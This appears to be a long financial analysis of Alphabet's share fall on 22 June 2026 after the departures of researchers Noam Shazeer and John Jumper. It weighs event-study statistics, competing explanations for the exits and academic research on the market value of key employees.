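Prices at the start of Monday's session provide some evidence that the departures contributed to the fall. The market opened mostly higher, but Alphabet's shares had already taken about half of their final loss by then, which suggests that weekend news was a cause. However, Nadella's interview was also weekend news, and other large technology shares weakened early too. Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, fell 4.7% on a day when most chip shares rose. Worry about Google could explain that drop, though Broadcom had already been falling for most of June.

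### Why one event at one company is a weak test

Event studies work best with many events. MacKinlay's survey illustrates the method with 600 earnings announcements by 30 companies. Averaging that many announcements reduces unrelated noise to about a twenty-fifth of its level for one, so even a small effect becomes visible. For Alphabet on 22 June, there is only one company and one day, so the noise can't be averaged out.

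The usual significance test also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and a study of a single event has no averaging to reduce the resulting error. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, a 2013 paper by Jonah Gelbach, Eric Helland and Jonathan Klick, proposes ranking the event day's abnormal return against the company's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If it is among the worst 5%, it counts as significant, whatever the shape of the curve.

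This test can be applied roughly to Alphabet. The fall on 22 June was its steepest since 7 May 2025, making it the worst of about 280 trading days, so it passes easily. But this ranking uses the raw fall rather than the abnormal one, so it includes the effect of whatever also pulled down Amazon and Microsoft. Ranking the abnormal falls would require the peers' daily prices for the whole period, and a gap of 1.7 points would probably rank much lower.

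*Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (Alon Brav and J. B. Heaton, 2015) argues that single-company event studies, which courts use to decide whether a false statement moved a share price, miss many real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. If the departures truly reduced Alphabet's value by 2%, or about $90 billion, the abnormal return would still have to be about −2.9% or lower to count as significant, given the estimated noise of 1.5% a day. That would happen only about a quarter of the time, when unrelated factors also pushed the price down. Any significant result would therefore overstate the true effect by about 45% or more.

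Thursday's flat result cannot rule out a real loss from Shazeer's exit, because ordinary noise could easily have hidden a fall of 1%, or $45 billion. People are studying Monday's fall because it was so large. Senior researchers often leave technology companies, and few people calculate an abnormal return when the shares barely move. Some of Monday's fall was therefore probably bad luck.

Even a very significant result would show only that something unusual happened to Alphabet. Identifying the cause depends on the timing, what analysts said, and the weakness of most other explanations.

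### A range for the departures

Comparing Alphabet with the S&P 500 gives the highest reasonable estimate of the departures' effect, about $190 billion, or 85% of the loss, after excluding the effect of its SpaceX stake. That figure is right only if Alphabet would otherwise have escaped the sell-off that hit Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, or if the departures caused that sell-off, and neither is likely. Comparing Alphabet with Amazon alone gives the lowest estimate, which is zero after the same adjustment.

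The average of the three peers is a more sensible starting point. Alphabet fell 1.7 percentage points more than that average, and SpaceX accounts for about 0.4 of those points, which leaves 1.3 points, or roughly $55 billion. Using only Meta, which fell the least of the three, raises the figure to nearly $110 billion. The departures plausibly account for a quarter to a half of Alphabet's loss on 22 June. This range is based on best guesses, and a statistical confidence interval would be wide enough to include zero.

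## What did investors take the departures to say about Google's AI strategy?

Even if the departures caused only a quarter of Alphabet's loss on 22 June 2026, they cost shareholders more than $50 billion, so investors were probably reacting to more than the loss of two employees. Kim reports that some took the resignations as a sign that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper believed OpenAI and Anthropic now had the upper hand in AI. Other commentators blamed the departures on Google's bureaucracy, its treatment of science or the pay on offer elsewhere. The investment research firm Morningstar thought the exits hardly mattered to the business.

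### What the two men said

The announcements gave no reasons for the departures, and Kahn noted on 23 June that neither man had given one since. Shazeer wrote only that it was "a difficult decision to move on", according to Quartz (2026). In a statement reproduced by Quartz, Alphabet thanked Jumper and wished him well. Follow-up articles in July and August quote no explanation from either man. Google later commented on staff turnover and its science teams, but not on why the two men left.

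Everyone who explained the exits was therefore guessing at motives. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), top researchers choosing an employer weigh the pay, the computing power they can use, the company's chance of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that lead responsibly. Many also expect AI systems to start improving themselves soon, and want to be at the right company when that happens. Shazeer and Jumper may have left for different reasons, and each may have had more than one.

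### Losing the war for talent

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said the two exits raised the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI". Parameter quotes him as saying that Google's models had led the field for several weeks in 2025, but that the company had "fallen off since". Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called Jumper's exit "a big loss for Google" and said Anthropic "got a special one".

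Luria's concern makes sense because a co-lead of Gemini sees test results for models that Google has not released and knows which experiments have failed. If he then goes to a competitor, investors may suspect that the unreleased work is disappointing. That inference is incomplete, though, because Shazeer presumably knew much less about OpenAI's position than about Google's, beyond what OpenAI's recruiters told him.

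In June, Google's models compared poorly with competitors' on public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Kahn writes that Google's top models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often ranked outside the first five. They trailed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and also from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which have far less money than Google.

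Those rankings probably made Google look a little weaker than it was, because Flash is its line of smaller, cheaper models and 3.1 Pro dated from February. Gemini 3.5 Pro would be a fairer test. Google had announced it in May and aimed to make it generally available in June. On the day the shares fell, Google had eight days left to meet that target, which it missed.

Even if Google had released its next top model on time, it would have come about four months after the previous one. During those months Anthropic had released Mythos, a new class of model that led the world at long tasks in coding and cybersecurity, and two significant updates to its Claude Opus model. But no customer could use Mythos when Kahn was writing, because the US government had put it and another Anthropic model, Fable, under export controls. Jumper was joining a company that could not sell its best models, so its immediate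 commercial position is unlikely to have attracted him.

Shazeer's timing only weakly supports Luria's concern. An engineer who expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to retake the lead might have stayed two more weeks to see it. But the end of a project is a natural time to leave, and the leaders of a model due in June would have finished most of their work on it.

Earlier in 2026 Jumper had moved to "Code Strike", a team Google set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Bloomberg, citing former employees, reported that Google had struggled to sell coding tools to businesses, according to Outlook Business. Jumper's move from Code Strike to Anthropic may be the best evidence for Luria's concern. It also makes it less surprising that the shares fell after his announcement, having barely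 moved after Shazeer's.

How far should two resignations change an investor's mind? Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work it out:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the exit if Google is slipping ÷ chance of the exit if it is not)

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 40% chance that Google is slipping. If a senior researcher is twice as likely to leave a slipping lab as a healthy one, the first departure raises that probability to 57%, and a second with the same ratio raises it to 73%. But both men may have had such good offers that they would probably have left anyway. If a researcher is only 1.2 times as likely to leave a slipping lab, the two departures together raise the probability from 40% to 49%.

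These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the two men decided independently. If one cause, such as a wave of good offers, drew both away, the second exit is weaker evidence that Google was slipping. The example also makes Thursday's calm harder to explain, because the first exit should have changed minds about as much as the second. An investor with more faith in Google, who initially put the chance that it was slipping at 10%, would raise it to 18% after Shazeer's exit and 31% after Jumper's. Jumper's exit would then matter more, but Shazeer's should still have lowered the share price a little.

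Google responded a month later, telling Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted (Axios, *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Both claims are relevant to whether Google was losing researchers in general, but they count everyone equally. Two departures barely change the attrition rate of a large laboratory, even if one of the two people was running its most important project.

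In the same week, Barret Zoph, a senior figure at OpenAI, also left his company for the second time, and Nvidia hired the team behind the startup Essential AI. Axios distinguishes these moves from those of Shazeer and Jumper, which it calls "genuine lab-to-lab defections". The lead in AI also changes often. Google had fallen behind before and recovered, so an investor could accept everything Luria said about June and still expect Google to catch up.

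### A slow and cautious company

Kahn put more weight on how Google works. The current and former Google DeepMind employees he talked to routinely described its culture as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. Some thought the criticisms in the old memo attributed to Shazeer were still valid. If so, Google had spent heavily to bring back its best-known critic without fixing what he had complained about.

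Kahn also suggests why this might have happened. The release of ChatGPT frightened Google into moving faster, because a chatbot that answers questions could replace a search engine. By 2026 that danger seemed to have passed, and Google may have returned to its old pace. It has billions of users, so it can do well with models that roughly match the competition. Kahn compares this to playing "not to lose". He thinks the strategy is viable for Alphabet, but that ambitious researchers won't want to work for a company that follows it.

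Alphabet's defenders reply that its caution is reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and spending their investors' funds, while Alphabet had profits to protect and a legal duty to its shareholders. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice also does more damage when it belongs to a company whose products billions of people already use. When Jeff Dean, another leader of Gemini, left in August to start a company, he told the *New York Times* that a team outside a public company has more freedom to make choices that aren't the most profitable, Fortune (2026) reports.

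The people Kahn interviewed had direct experience of Google, which most analysts do not. But former employees chose to leave, so they are likely to be more critical than average. Axios spoke to half a dozen current and former staff in July. One, who had worked on training models, said Google had neglected agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software over many steps, because it was hurrying to defend search against ChatGPT. This complaint is more about priorities than speed, since a company can move quickly and still be late in coding if its best people are working on something else.

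Some staff were unhappy for reasons unrelated to the AI race, so low morale at DeepMind isn't good evidence of bureaucracy. In April Google agreed to let the US military use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they resigned over it. Axios' sources said the agreement often came up in exit interviews. Google denies that many people left because of it, and nobody has linked it to Shazeer's or Jumper's departure.

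For shareholders, a slow organisation is in some ways worse than a weak model, because Google can replace a model within months but can't speed up its managers' decisions by buying more chips. But the complaint was old. Shazeer first left over it in 2021, and Google's models still reached the top in 2025. Investors had known about the bureaucracy for years, so it can explain a sudden fall only if the exits convinced them that it had got worse.

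### Science and the AlphaFold team

Some people took Jumper's exit as a sign that Google DeepMind cared less about science than it used to. The laboratory had made its name by giving a dedicated team one hard scientific problem, most notably with AlphaFold. Kahn reported a sense that science had become a lower priority since ChatGPT appeared, although DeepMind still had a large science team and had built a Gemini-based system to help researchers in many fields. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said his company planned to do more in biology.

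Stronger evidence appeared five weeks after the fall, when the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. The Decoder reported that two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were following him to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said of its old approach, "The strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds general systems, powered by Gemini, that are meant to assist scientists and eventually do part of their work.

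The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* offers two interpretations. The kind one is that AlphaFold had achieved its goal and its team was free to work on something new. The harsh one is that the laboratory best known for deep science had joined the same race as everyone else and was losing its top researchers to the companies ahead of it.

Outside scientists mostly took a charitable view of the breakup of the AlphaFold team. John Moult, who co-founded the competition that AlphaFold won, told Scientific American that DeepMind had met the goal it set itself. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said, "I'd do exactly the same." A DeepMind spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year before. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* adds that other groups had reproduced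 and extended much of the work. Some hard problems remain, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it functions, but they don't need to be solved at Google.

DeepMind said the moves reflected changing scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Financial Times* story. This explanation fits both interpretations.

A shift away from science may explain why Jumper left, but it doesn't explain well why the shares fell. AlphaFold earned Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis' decision to give it away reportedly caused friction inside the company. An investor who cared only about profits might have been pleased to see Jumper move from proteins to coding. Selling because DeepMind neglected science makes sense mainly for investors who expected its research to produce valuable businesses later, as AlphaFold had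 already led to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

### Pay and pre-IPO equity

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic offered more money. Kim reports that The Motley Fool called higher pay "a plausible explanation" and warned against treating the exits as proof of a wider decline at Google. Both labs expected to hold an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, within months, so they could offer staff shares or options before then.

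Google could match the dollar value of such an offer more easily than its potential to grow. Suppose Google and a private lab each offer a researcher shares worth $50 million. If the lab's value rises from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion, the researcher's shares triple to $150 million. Alphabet was worth about $4.48 trillion before the fall, so it would have to reach more than $13 trillion to produce the same gain. The lab's shares are riskier, and employees may have to wait after the IPO before they can sell, but a researcher who is already rich can take that risk.

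The approaching IPOs also gave people a reason to move in June, because someone who joined before the offering might receive shares at a lower valuation than later hires. Two senior people could therefore leave in the same week without having learned anything bad about Gemini. Webull cites a CNBC report that at least five researchers from Google's core AI team left for rival labs within seven days. Either a common deadline or a collapse of confidence in Google could explain that many exits at once.

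Kahn thought money was an unlikely explanation. Shazeer was already rich from the Character.AI deal, and both men had probably received the special, fast-vesting stock options that Google had introduced to stop companies such as Meta from hiring its researchers. Jumper, whom Kahn had interviewed many times, didn't seem to care mainly about money. Kahn concluded that Jumper must have thought the scientific opportunity at Anthropic was better, which would be worse news for Google.

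This is only an informed impression, and Kahn says he doesn't know Shazeer. Rich people often accept more money, and Kahn concedes that there is a difference between being rich and having the kind of fortune an IPO might create.

When a lab pays in shares, it is also hard to tell whether a researcher joined for the pay or out of confidence in the lab. A researcher who accepts Anthropic stock instead of Alphabet stock is betting that Anthropic will do well, but that bet depends on the share price as well as the technology. Jumper could have believed that Google had the better laboratory and still thought that Anthropic's shares had more room to rise. In that case, investors could learn something from the departures about how undervalued Anthropic was, but very little about Gemini.

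Even if money fully explained the departures, Alphabet's shareholders had reason to worry, because Google would have to pay its remaining researchers more. Parameter describes pay packages of at least $100 million. Giving 100 people an extra $100 million each would cost $10 billion, less than a fifth of even the low estimate of how much the departures reduced Alphabet's value. Investors who sold because of the exits must therefore have feared something more expensive than pay rises.

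### Morningstar's case for buying

Morningstar told investors that the fall was an opportunity to buy. In its stock note, *Alphabet*, the firm kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share. Fair value is what an analyst thinks a share is worth, regardless of its market price. The estimate was 24% above the closing price on 22 June. Morningstar already thought the shares were undervalued before anyone could react to Jumper's exit, when the estimate was 18% above the 18 June close.

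The firm's argument was that Google owns almost every part of the business of supplying AI:

| Part of the business | What Google has |
|---|---|
| Energy | Intersect, a company that it acquired |
| Chips | TPUs, which it designs itself |
| Data centres | Google Cloud |
| Models | Gemini |
| Products | Search, YouTube |

Each part can save Google money or bring in revenue, and Shazeer and Jumper worked on only one of them. Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, so if Anthropic's Claude beats Gemini, Google loses some Gemini customers but sells Anthropic more computing power. Morningstar says this makes Alphabet less dependent on Gemini's success. It also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need sales now, while Alphabet can wait years for projects such as robotics and nuclear fusion to pay off.

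Alphabet's results supported this view. Two days before the fall, Liverance (2026) wrote in *Google Losing Top AI Executive Is 'The Most Significant AI Talent Move'* that Shazeer's exit was "probably not" a reason to sell. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 63% in a year to $20 billion, and its backlog of orders had nearly doubled to more than $460 billion. Paying monthly users of Gemini Enterprise, the version for businesses, had risen 40% in a quarter. No analyst rated the shares a "sell", though analysts seldom give large companies that rating. Liverance thought the main risk was that others would follow Shazeer, and Jumper had announced his exit the day before the article appeared.

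Strong first-quarter results can't rule out that Gemini was falling behind in June 2026, because revenue depends on earlier decisions. Customers who signed contracts in 2025 were buying what Google could offer then, and any effect on sales would come later.

Morningstar also assumed that Gemini would remain good enough. It expected Google to sell computing power to Anthropic and use the rest to "keep Gemini competitive", mostly to benefit advertising. Nobody outside Google knew how far Gemini could fall behind before search users noticed. Kahn agreed that Google's enormous reach would probably be enough if its models roughly kept up, but Luria worried that they wouldn't.

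Satya Nadella's claim that AI models were becoming a commodity partly supports Morningstar's case. If customers don't care whose model they use, the advantage goes to companies with cheap computing power and popular products, and Google has both.

### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations were plausible on 22 June, and more than one could be true, but they led to different expectations about what would happen next.

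| Explanation | What else should happen if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's models are falling behind | More of Gemini's senior staff leave for the labs in front; Gemini 3.5 Pro is late or disappointing | Gemini soon regains the lead |
| Google is slow and cautious | People leave for startups as well as rivals; finished models wait a long time for approval | Delays turn out to have technical causes |
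| Science has lost priority | Jumper works on biology at Anthropic; scientists leave faster than engineers | Jumper works mainly on coding |
| Rivals pay better | Other listed companies also lose researchers; exits slow down after the IPOs | Exits continue at the same rate after the IPOs |
| The business barely depends on two people | Cloud and search keep growing while Gemini ranks low | Customers leave Google for better models |

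The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro is only limited evidence that Google is losing its technical edge, because too many approval meetings could also delay a model. Where departing researchers go is more informative. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, had left to found a startup called Ineffable Intelligence. A researcher who only wanted to join the leading lab would not have done that, so his choice fits better with frustration at a big company or the hope of owning a large part of a new one.

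The IPOs offer the best test of whether pre-IPO equity was what mainly drew Google's researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic, since they remove that motive and leave the others in place. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, a new recruit receives them at roughly the market price. If researchers kept leaving Google for the two labs at the same rate after that, the equity could not have been the main reason.

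The most reasonable conclusion in June was that the departures were mildly bad news about Gemini. Jumper's move from the coding team to Anthropic is hard to dismiss, and the rankings supported the same conclusion. But the rankings were already public, and the offers of pre-IPO equity gave both men a good reason to leave even a healthy laboratory.

### Who sold the shares?

The comments from Luria, Ives and Morningstar are not evidence of who sold the shares. None of the three named a fund that had sold because of Shazeer or Jumper, and Morningstar's note states that its authors own no shares in the companies it mentions. Analysts talk to many people who invest, so they may well know what worries investors. But reporters also ask analysts to explain every large fall, and two famous resignations are easier to give as a reason than a change in bond yields.

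Some investors were buying Alphabet shares on 22 June while others sold. Some sellers may have agreed with Luria, while others may have been cutting their holdings in all the big spenders on AI, or using computer programs that sell when a price drops. Large US investment managers have to disclose what they own at the end of each quarter, but the filings don't show what they sold on a particular day or why.

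According to Webull, the shares lost their gains later that week after CNBC reported that more Google researchers planned to leave. Investors seem to have been paying attention to departures, although Nasdaq futures, which track expected prices for technology shares, were also down 1.26%.

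## Can two researchers be worth $225 billion?

Writing about John Jumper and a loss of $250 billion, Keithen Drury of The Motley Fool asked, "can one employee really be worth that much to a company?" Drury doubted it, because Alphabet was a strong business with plenty of other brilliant engineers, and both Jumper and Noam Shazeer would need time to get up to speed before their new employers gained much.

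Drury is almost certainly right about the value of the work the two men would have done at Google. But a company's market value can fall by more than that, because a resignation may also change what investors believe about the rest of the company.

### Direct loss and revised beliefs

The direct loss is the profit Google misses because the two men no longer work there. It includes profit from the models they would have designed, the help they would have given colleagues, and any sales Google loses to OpenAI or Anthropic because the men now work for those companies. Google would suffer this loss even if no investor heard about the departures.

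Alphabet's shares can also fall because investors come to think Google was never as good as they had supposed. This can happen even if Google is exactly as good as it was the day before and can replace both men by the end of the month.

Comparing Alphabet with similar companies suggested that the departures cost it roughly $55 billion to $110 billion. The textbook formula for a share price gives a sense of how much lost profit that would take. Suppose again that investors require 9% a year and expect payments to shareholders to grow by 4%. Each year's payment is then worth 1.04 ÷ 1.09, or about 95%, as much today as the previous year's. The share of the price that comes from the first n years is

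1 − (1.04 ÷ 1.09)ⁿ

Only 9% of the share price comes from the first two years of Alphabet's payments, so even a bad setback lowers the price only slightly if it is short. The table shows how far the payments would have to fall to produce a given loss.

| Length of the setback | Share of the price at stake | Cut needed to lose $55 billion | Cut needed to lose $225 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 14% | 56% |
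| 5 years | 21% | 6% | 24% |
| 10 years | 37% | 3% | 13% |
| Permanent | 100% | 1.2% | 5% |

Losing two researchers seems unlikely to take 14% off Alphabet's profits for two years, because most of its revenue comes from advertising and AI laboratories replace their best models every few months. A direct loss of $55 billion is plausible only if the damage lasts for many years.

Averages may be a poor guide to the value of someone like Shazeer, who helped to invent the Transformer and might invent something comparable again. A one in a hundred chance of an invention that adds $1 trillion to Alphabet's value is worth $10 billion today, which is a lot for one employee but much less than $55 billion. Even the Transformer, which Google published, didn't give the company a lasting lead.

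### How beliefs alone could move the price

An invented example shows how the price could fall by 5% without any direct loss. Suppose investors give Google a 70% chance of staying a leader in AI. If it does, the company is worth 100. If it falls behind, it is worth 20% less, or 80. The price today is an average of the two, weighted by their chances:

(0.70 × 100) + (0.30 × 80) = 94

Then two senior researchers leave in the same week. Investors think there was a 5% chance of this at a leader and a 15% chance at a laggard. Out of 1,000 imaginary Googles, 700 are leaders, and 35 of those lose both researchers. The other 300 are laggards, and 45 of those do. That makes 80 companies with two empty desks, and only 35 of them, or 44%, are leaders. The new price is

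(0.4375 × 100) + (0.5625 × 80) = 88.75

The company has lost 5.6% of its value, which would be $250 billion at Alphabet's value before the fall. The calculation leaves out the value of what the two researchers would have done if they had stayed.

The result depends on how much likelier the exits are at a laggard than at a leader:

| Chance of both exits at a leader | Chance at a laggard | Chance that Google is a leader, after the exits | Fall in value | Loss at Alphabet's size |
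|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 70% | none | none |
| 10% | 13% | 64% | 1.2% | $55 billion |
| 15% | 25% | 58% | 2.5% | $110 billion |
| 5% | 10% | 54% | 3.4% | $155 billion |
| 5% | 15% | 44% | 5.6% | $250 billion |

If the two researchers were equally likely to leave whether Google's laboratory was healthy or in trouble, their exits would not justify any fall in the shares. That would be the case if they left for pre-IPO equity, which would tempt people at a healthy laboratory just as much.

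Drury thought the two men were unlikely to have left over pay, since Alphabet can afford to pay its best people whatever it wants, and suggested that they may have disliked the company's direction. This weakens Drury's case for staying calm. If the men didn't leave for money, their departures are better evidence that something was wrong at Google, and a large fall in the shares is easier to justify.

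A busy job market has the opposite effect. Axios described many departures across the major AI laboratories that week. If researchers are changing jobs throughout the industry, two exits become more likely at any laboratory, whether it is leading or behind. Raising both chances in the original example by ten percentage points, from 5% and 15% to 15% and 25%, shrinks the fall from 5.6% to 2.5%.

The second and third rows of the table match the range of $55 billion to $110 billion, so investors need only have thought that a struggling Google was 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely to lose both men as a successful one, which isn't an extreme belief. The match doesn't prove that they reasoned this way, because other invented numbers would fit too. The size of the fall depends as much on the gap in value between a leader and a laggard as on the odds. If Morningstar is right that Alphabet depends little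 on Gemini, a laggard might be worth only 5% less, and the fall in the original example would be 1.3% instead of 5.6%.

The same arithmetic applies when nobody leaves. In the original example, investors who saw both researchers stay should raise their estimate of the chance of leadership from 70% to 72%, which would add 0.5% to the price. Gains that small go unreported, but the fall in the rare week when researchers leave has to be large enough to offset all of them.

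### Sudden deaths and share prices

Economists can isolate the direct loss by studying people who die suddenly. An executive who resigns may have seen trouble coming, and a board that dismisses one has already decided something is wrong. Investors learn nothing similar about the employer from a fatal car accident. *Good and Bad CEOs* (2026) uses this reasoning to study 449 chief executives of listed US companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Unlike other changes of chief executive, these deaths occur mostly at random.

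Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, also looked at other senior executives. They found 520 who had died between 1991 and 2008 and kept the 149 whose deaths were sudden, mostly from heart attacks and accidents. They left out suicides, which might have been related to the company's situation, and deaths that coincided with other important company news.

Over the three days around a death, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.22% after adjusting for the market. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.63% to a rise of 0.19%, so the true average could be zero. The shares rose in 63 of the 149 cases, which suggests that investors expected the replacement to be better value for money.

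A 1.22% fall in Alphabet's shares would be almost exactly $55 billion, which coincidentally matches the low estimate of what the departures cost. The average company in the sample was worth $1.5 billion, so its shareholders lost about $18 million. More than half of the executives who died were chief executives, with influence over everything their companies did, whereas Shazeer shared the leadership of one product with two other people and Jumper did not run a major part of Alphabet's business.

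Nguyen and Nielsen also estimated that executives kept 71% of the extra value a good executive creates, with the rest going to shareholders. If the same were true of AI researchers, their pay would indicate how much shareholders lose when a researcher leaves. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million. At a 71% share, a researcher who earns $500 million would create about $700 million of value, leaving about $200 million for shareholders. Losing two such researchers would cost shareholders about $400 million, less than 1% of $55 billion.

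The answer changes a lot if stars keep much less of the value they create. Nguyen and Nielsen mention a model in which chief executives keep only 2% of the value they create. At that rate, two researchers earning $500 million each would be worth $49 billion to shareholders. But competition for AI researchers should push their share up, because a researcher who creates $25 billion of value can ask a competitor for much more than $500 million. Google's spending also suggests a smaller number. The whole $2.7 billion Character.AI deal, which paid for more than Shazeer's return, was about a twentieth of $55 billion.

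Those offers are also exceptional. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a 2026 study of 42,000 AI researchers, found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics.

### Small companies and large ones

Some companies lose a large part of their value when one person leaves. In *Key Human Capital*, Israelsen and Yonker (2017) identified such companies by their disclosures of "key man" life insurance, which pays the company if an important employee dies. The most exposed companies lost 8% of their value after announcing that a key employee was leaving. These employees were four times as likely as top managers to hold a PhD, so they seem similar to Jumper and Shazeer.

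The companies in the study seem unlike Alphabet, because they were younger, smaller and growing fast, and their knowledge was concentrated in a few people they couldn't replace. An 8% fall at a company worth $500 million is $40 million, which one scientist could plausibly be worth. To explain a similar percentage fall at Alphabet, a scientist would have to be worth thousands of times more. The study also covers departures in general, so the 8% may reflect investors' revised beliefs about the company as well as the direct loss.

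Aswath Damodaran, who teaches company valuation at NYU Stern, says that key people tend to matter less as a business grows. He makes an exception for Tesla, where he thinks Elon Musk's effect on the company's value has grown. But Musk runs Tesla and is its public face, while many Alphabet shareholders had probably never heard of Jumper before June.

A talented researcher should be worth more to a company with billions of users than to a startup, because a better model design can improve every product that uses it at little extra cost. But Google can also afford more people who might have had the same idea, which would make losing any one of them matter less. Which effect is stronger depends on how rare the researcher's ability is, and a study of small companies can't show that.

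Bendeck and Waller (1999), in *The Wealth Effects of Non-Senior Management Departures from Investment Banks*, study a closer parallel to the events of June 2026. Investment banks, like AI laboratories, depend on skilled people who can leave for a competitor. They separate a "real effect" from an "information effect", much like the distinction between direct loss and revised beliefs. Shares fell on average when banks lost managers below the top level, but did not react when they lost senior ones.

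Their explanation is that the real effect obscures the information effect when a senior manager leaves. A new boss might improve a bank, offsetting the bad news of the old one's exit. Shazeer and Jumper were senior researchers but not top executives of Alphabet, so they probably resemble the first group more. The losses were also worse at banks that had been performing well, since investors who already think badly of a company have less reason to change their minds. Alphabet's shares had more than doubled from their 12-month low.

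### What colleagues lose

When a researcher leaves, the people who worked with them may also become less productive, which adds to the company's loss. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured this effect using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. It examined 5,267 pairs, each made up of a scientist who died and a co-author, and compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent collaborator was still alive. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

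The fall was steeper for collaborators who worked on closely related topics, but no steeper for those whose famous colleague was well connected at the US agency that funds medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas rather than someone who could help them get funding. By that reasoning, Shazeer's exit would hurt researchers working on model architecture more than the rest of Google's AI staff. But the study covers university scientists, who choose their own subjects, whereas Google can move people onto a neglected problem.

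Evidence from inventors, many of whom work for companies, is more reassuring for an employer. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. It matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then followed the co-inventors of both groups.

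Eight years after an inventor died, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15%. These losses built up slowly and were greater in teams that had worked together closely. They were much greater when the inventor who died had been in the top 2% for citations.

Inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the person who died suffered no significant harm. They produced slightly more patents afterwards, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources for them. Jaravel and colleagues infer that companies can replace one inventor with another fairly well, but that an inventor's own collaborators can't.

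Suppose Shazeer had 20 close collaborators at Google and each became 15% less productive. Google would lose the equivalent of three more researchers. Even if the true effect were several times larger, it would be worth far less than $55 billion. Because the decline would be slow, the direct loss would hardly show in Alphabet's results for the first few quarters, so good results soon after June cannot rule it out.

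A team's value seems to come from the experience its members build up by working together. Jumper's exit therefore looks like a smaller loss, because Google had already given up much of the AlphaFold team's shared experience by moving most of the paper's original authors to other work. Shazeer had been back for less than two years, though he had previously spent two decades at the company.

Losing a star may have benefits. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after an eminent life scientist died, people who had never worked with the scientist published more in the same field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still in the field. Drury speculated that Alphabet's managers may have let the two men go partly so that new talent could rise. Nothing the company said supports that, but the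 departures could have a similar effect. However, the new ideas in the study came from outsiders, and in AI many outsiders work for competitors.

Google can also recruit. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that AI talent shifted heavily towards the top technology companies between 2005 and 2020. Having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of these companies within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A company can replace some of what a star does by hiring several good people, even if none of them is another Shazeer.

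The departures could also lead other employees to leave, and that further loss could be large. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 study using US Census data, found that more employees leave after a startup's founder dies prematurely, especially in older and larger startups. These employees had learned nothing new about the company's prospects from the death, so the loss of a leader can apparently be enough to make people more likely to leave. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper founded Google, but two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic. Each further exit adds to the direct loss and gives investors another reason for doubt.

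### What the new employer gains

Studies of researchers' deaths leave out part of the direct loss from a resignation, because a researcher who resigns may help a competitor. The size of that part depends on whether star researchers continue to excel after they move.

Groysberg, Lee and Nanda examined this in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a study of Wall Street analysts, who research companies and recommend shares. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda gives the sample as analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. On average, star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Much of their success had apparently depended on the bank they left. The results varied with the kind of move:

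| Kind of move | What happened to the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a weaker bank, or without teammates | The sharpest decline |
| To a bank of similar strength | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a stronger bank, or with teammates | No significant decline |

If AI researchers are similar, OpenAI and Anthropic would get the full benefit of Shazeer and Jumper only if the companies were better places to do research than Google, or if colleagues moved too. At an equally good laboratory, the two men might need a couple of years to perform as well as they did at Google, which would support Drury's view that competitors would not improve overnight. The comparison is far from perfect because an analyst works with clients and a few assistants, while a model designer needs enormous computing power and may bring knowledge of what a competitor has already tried.

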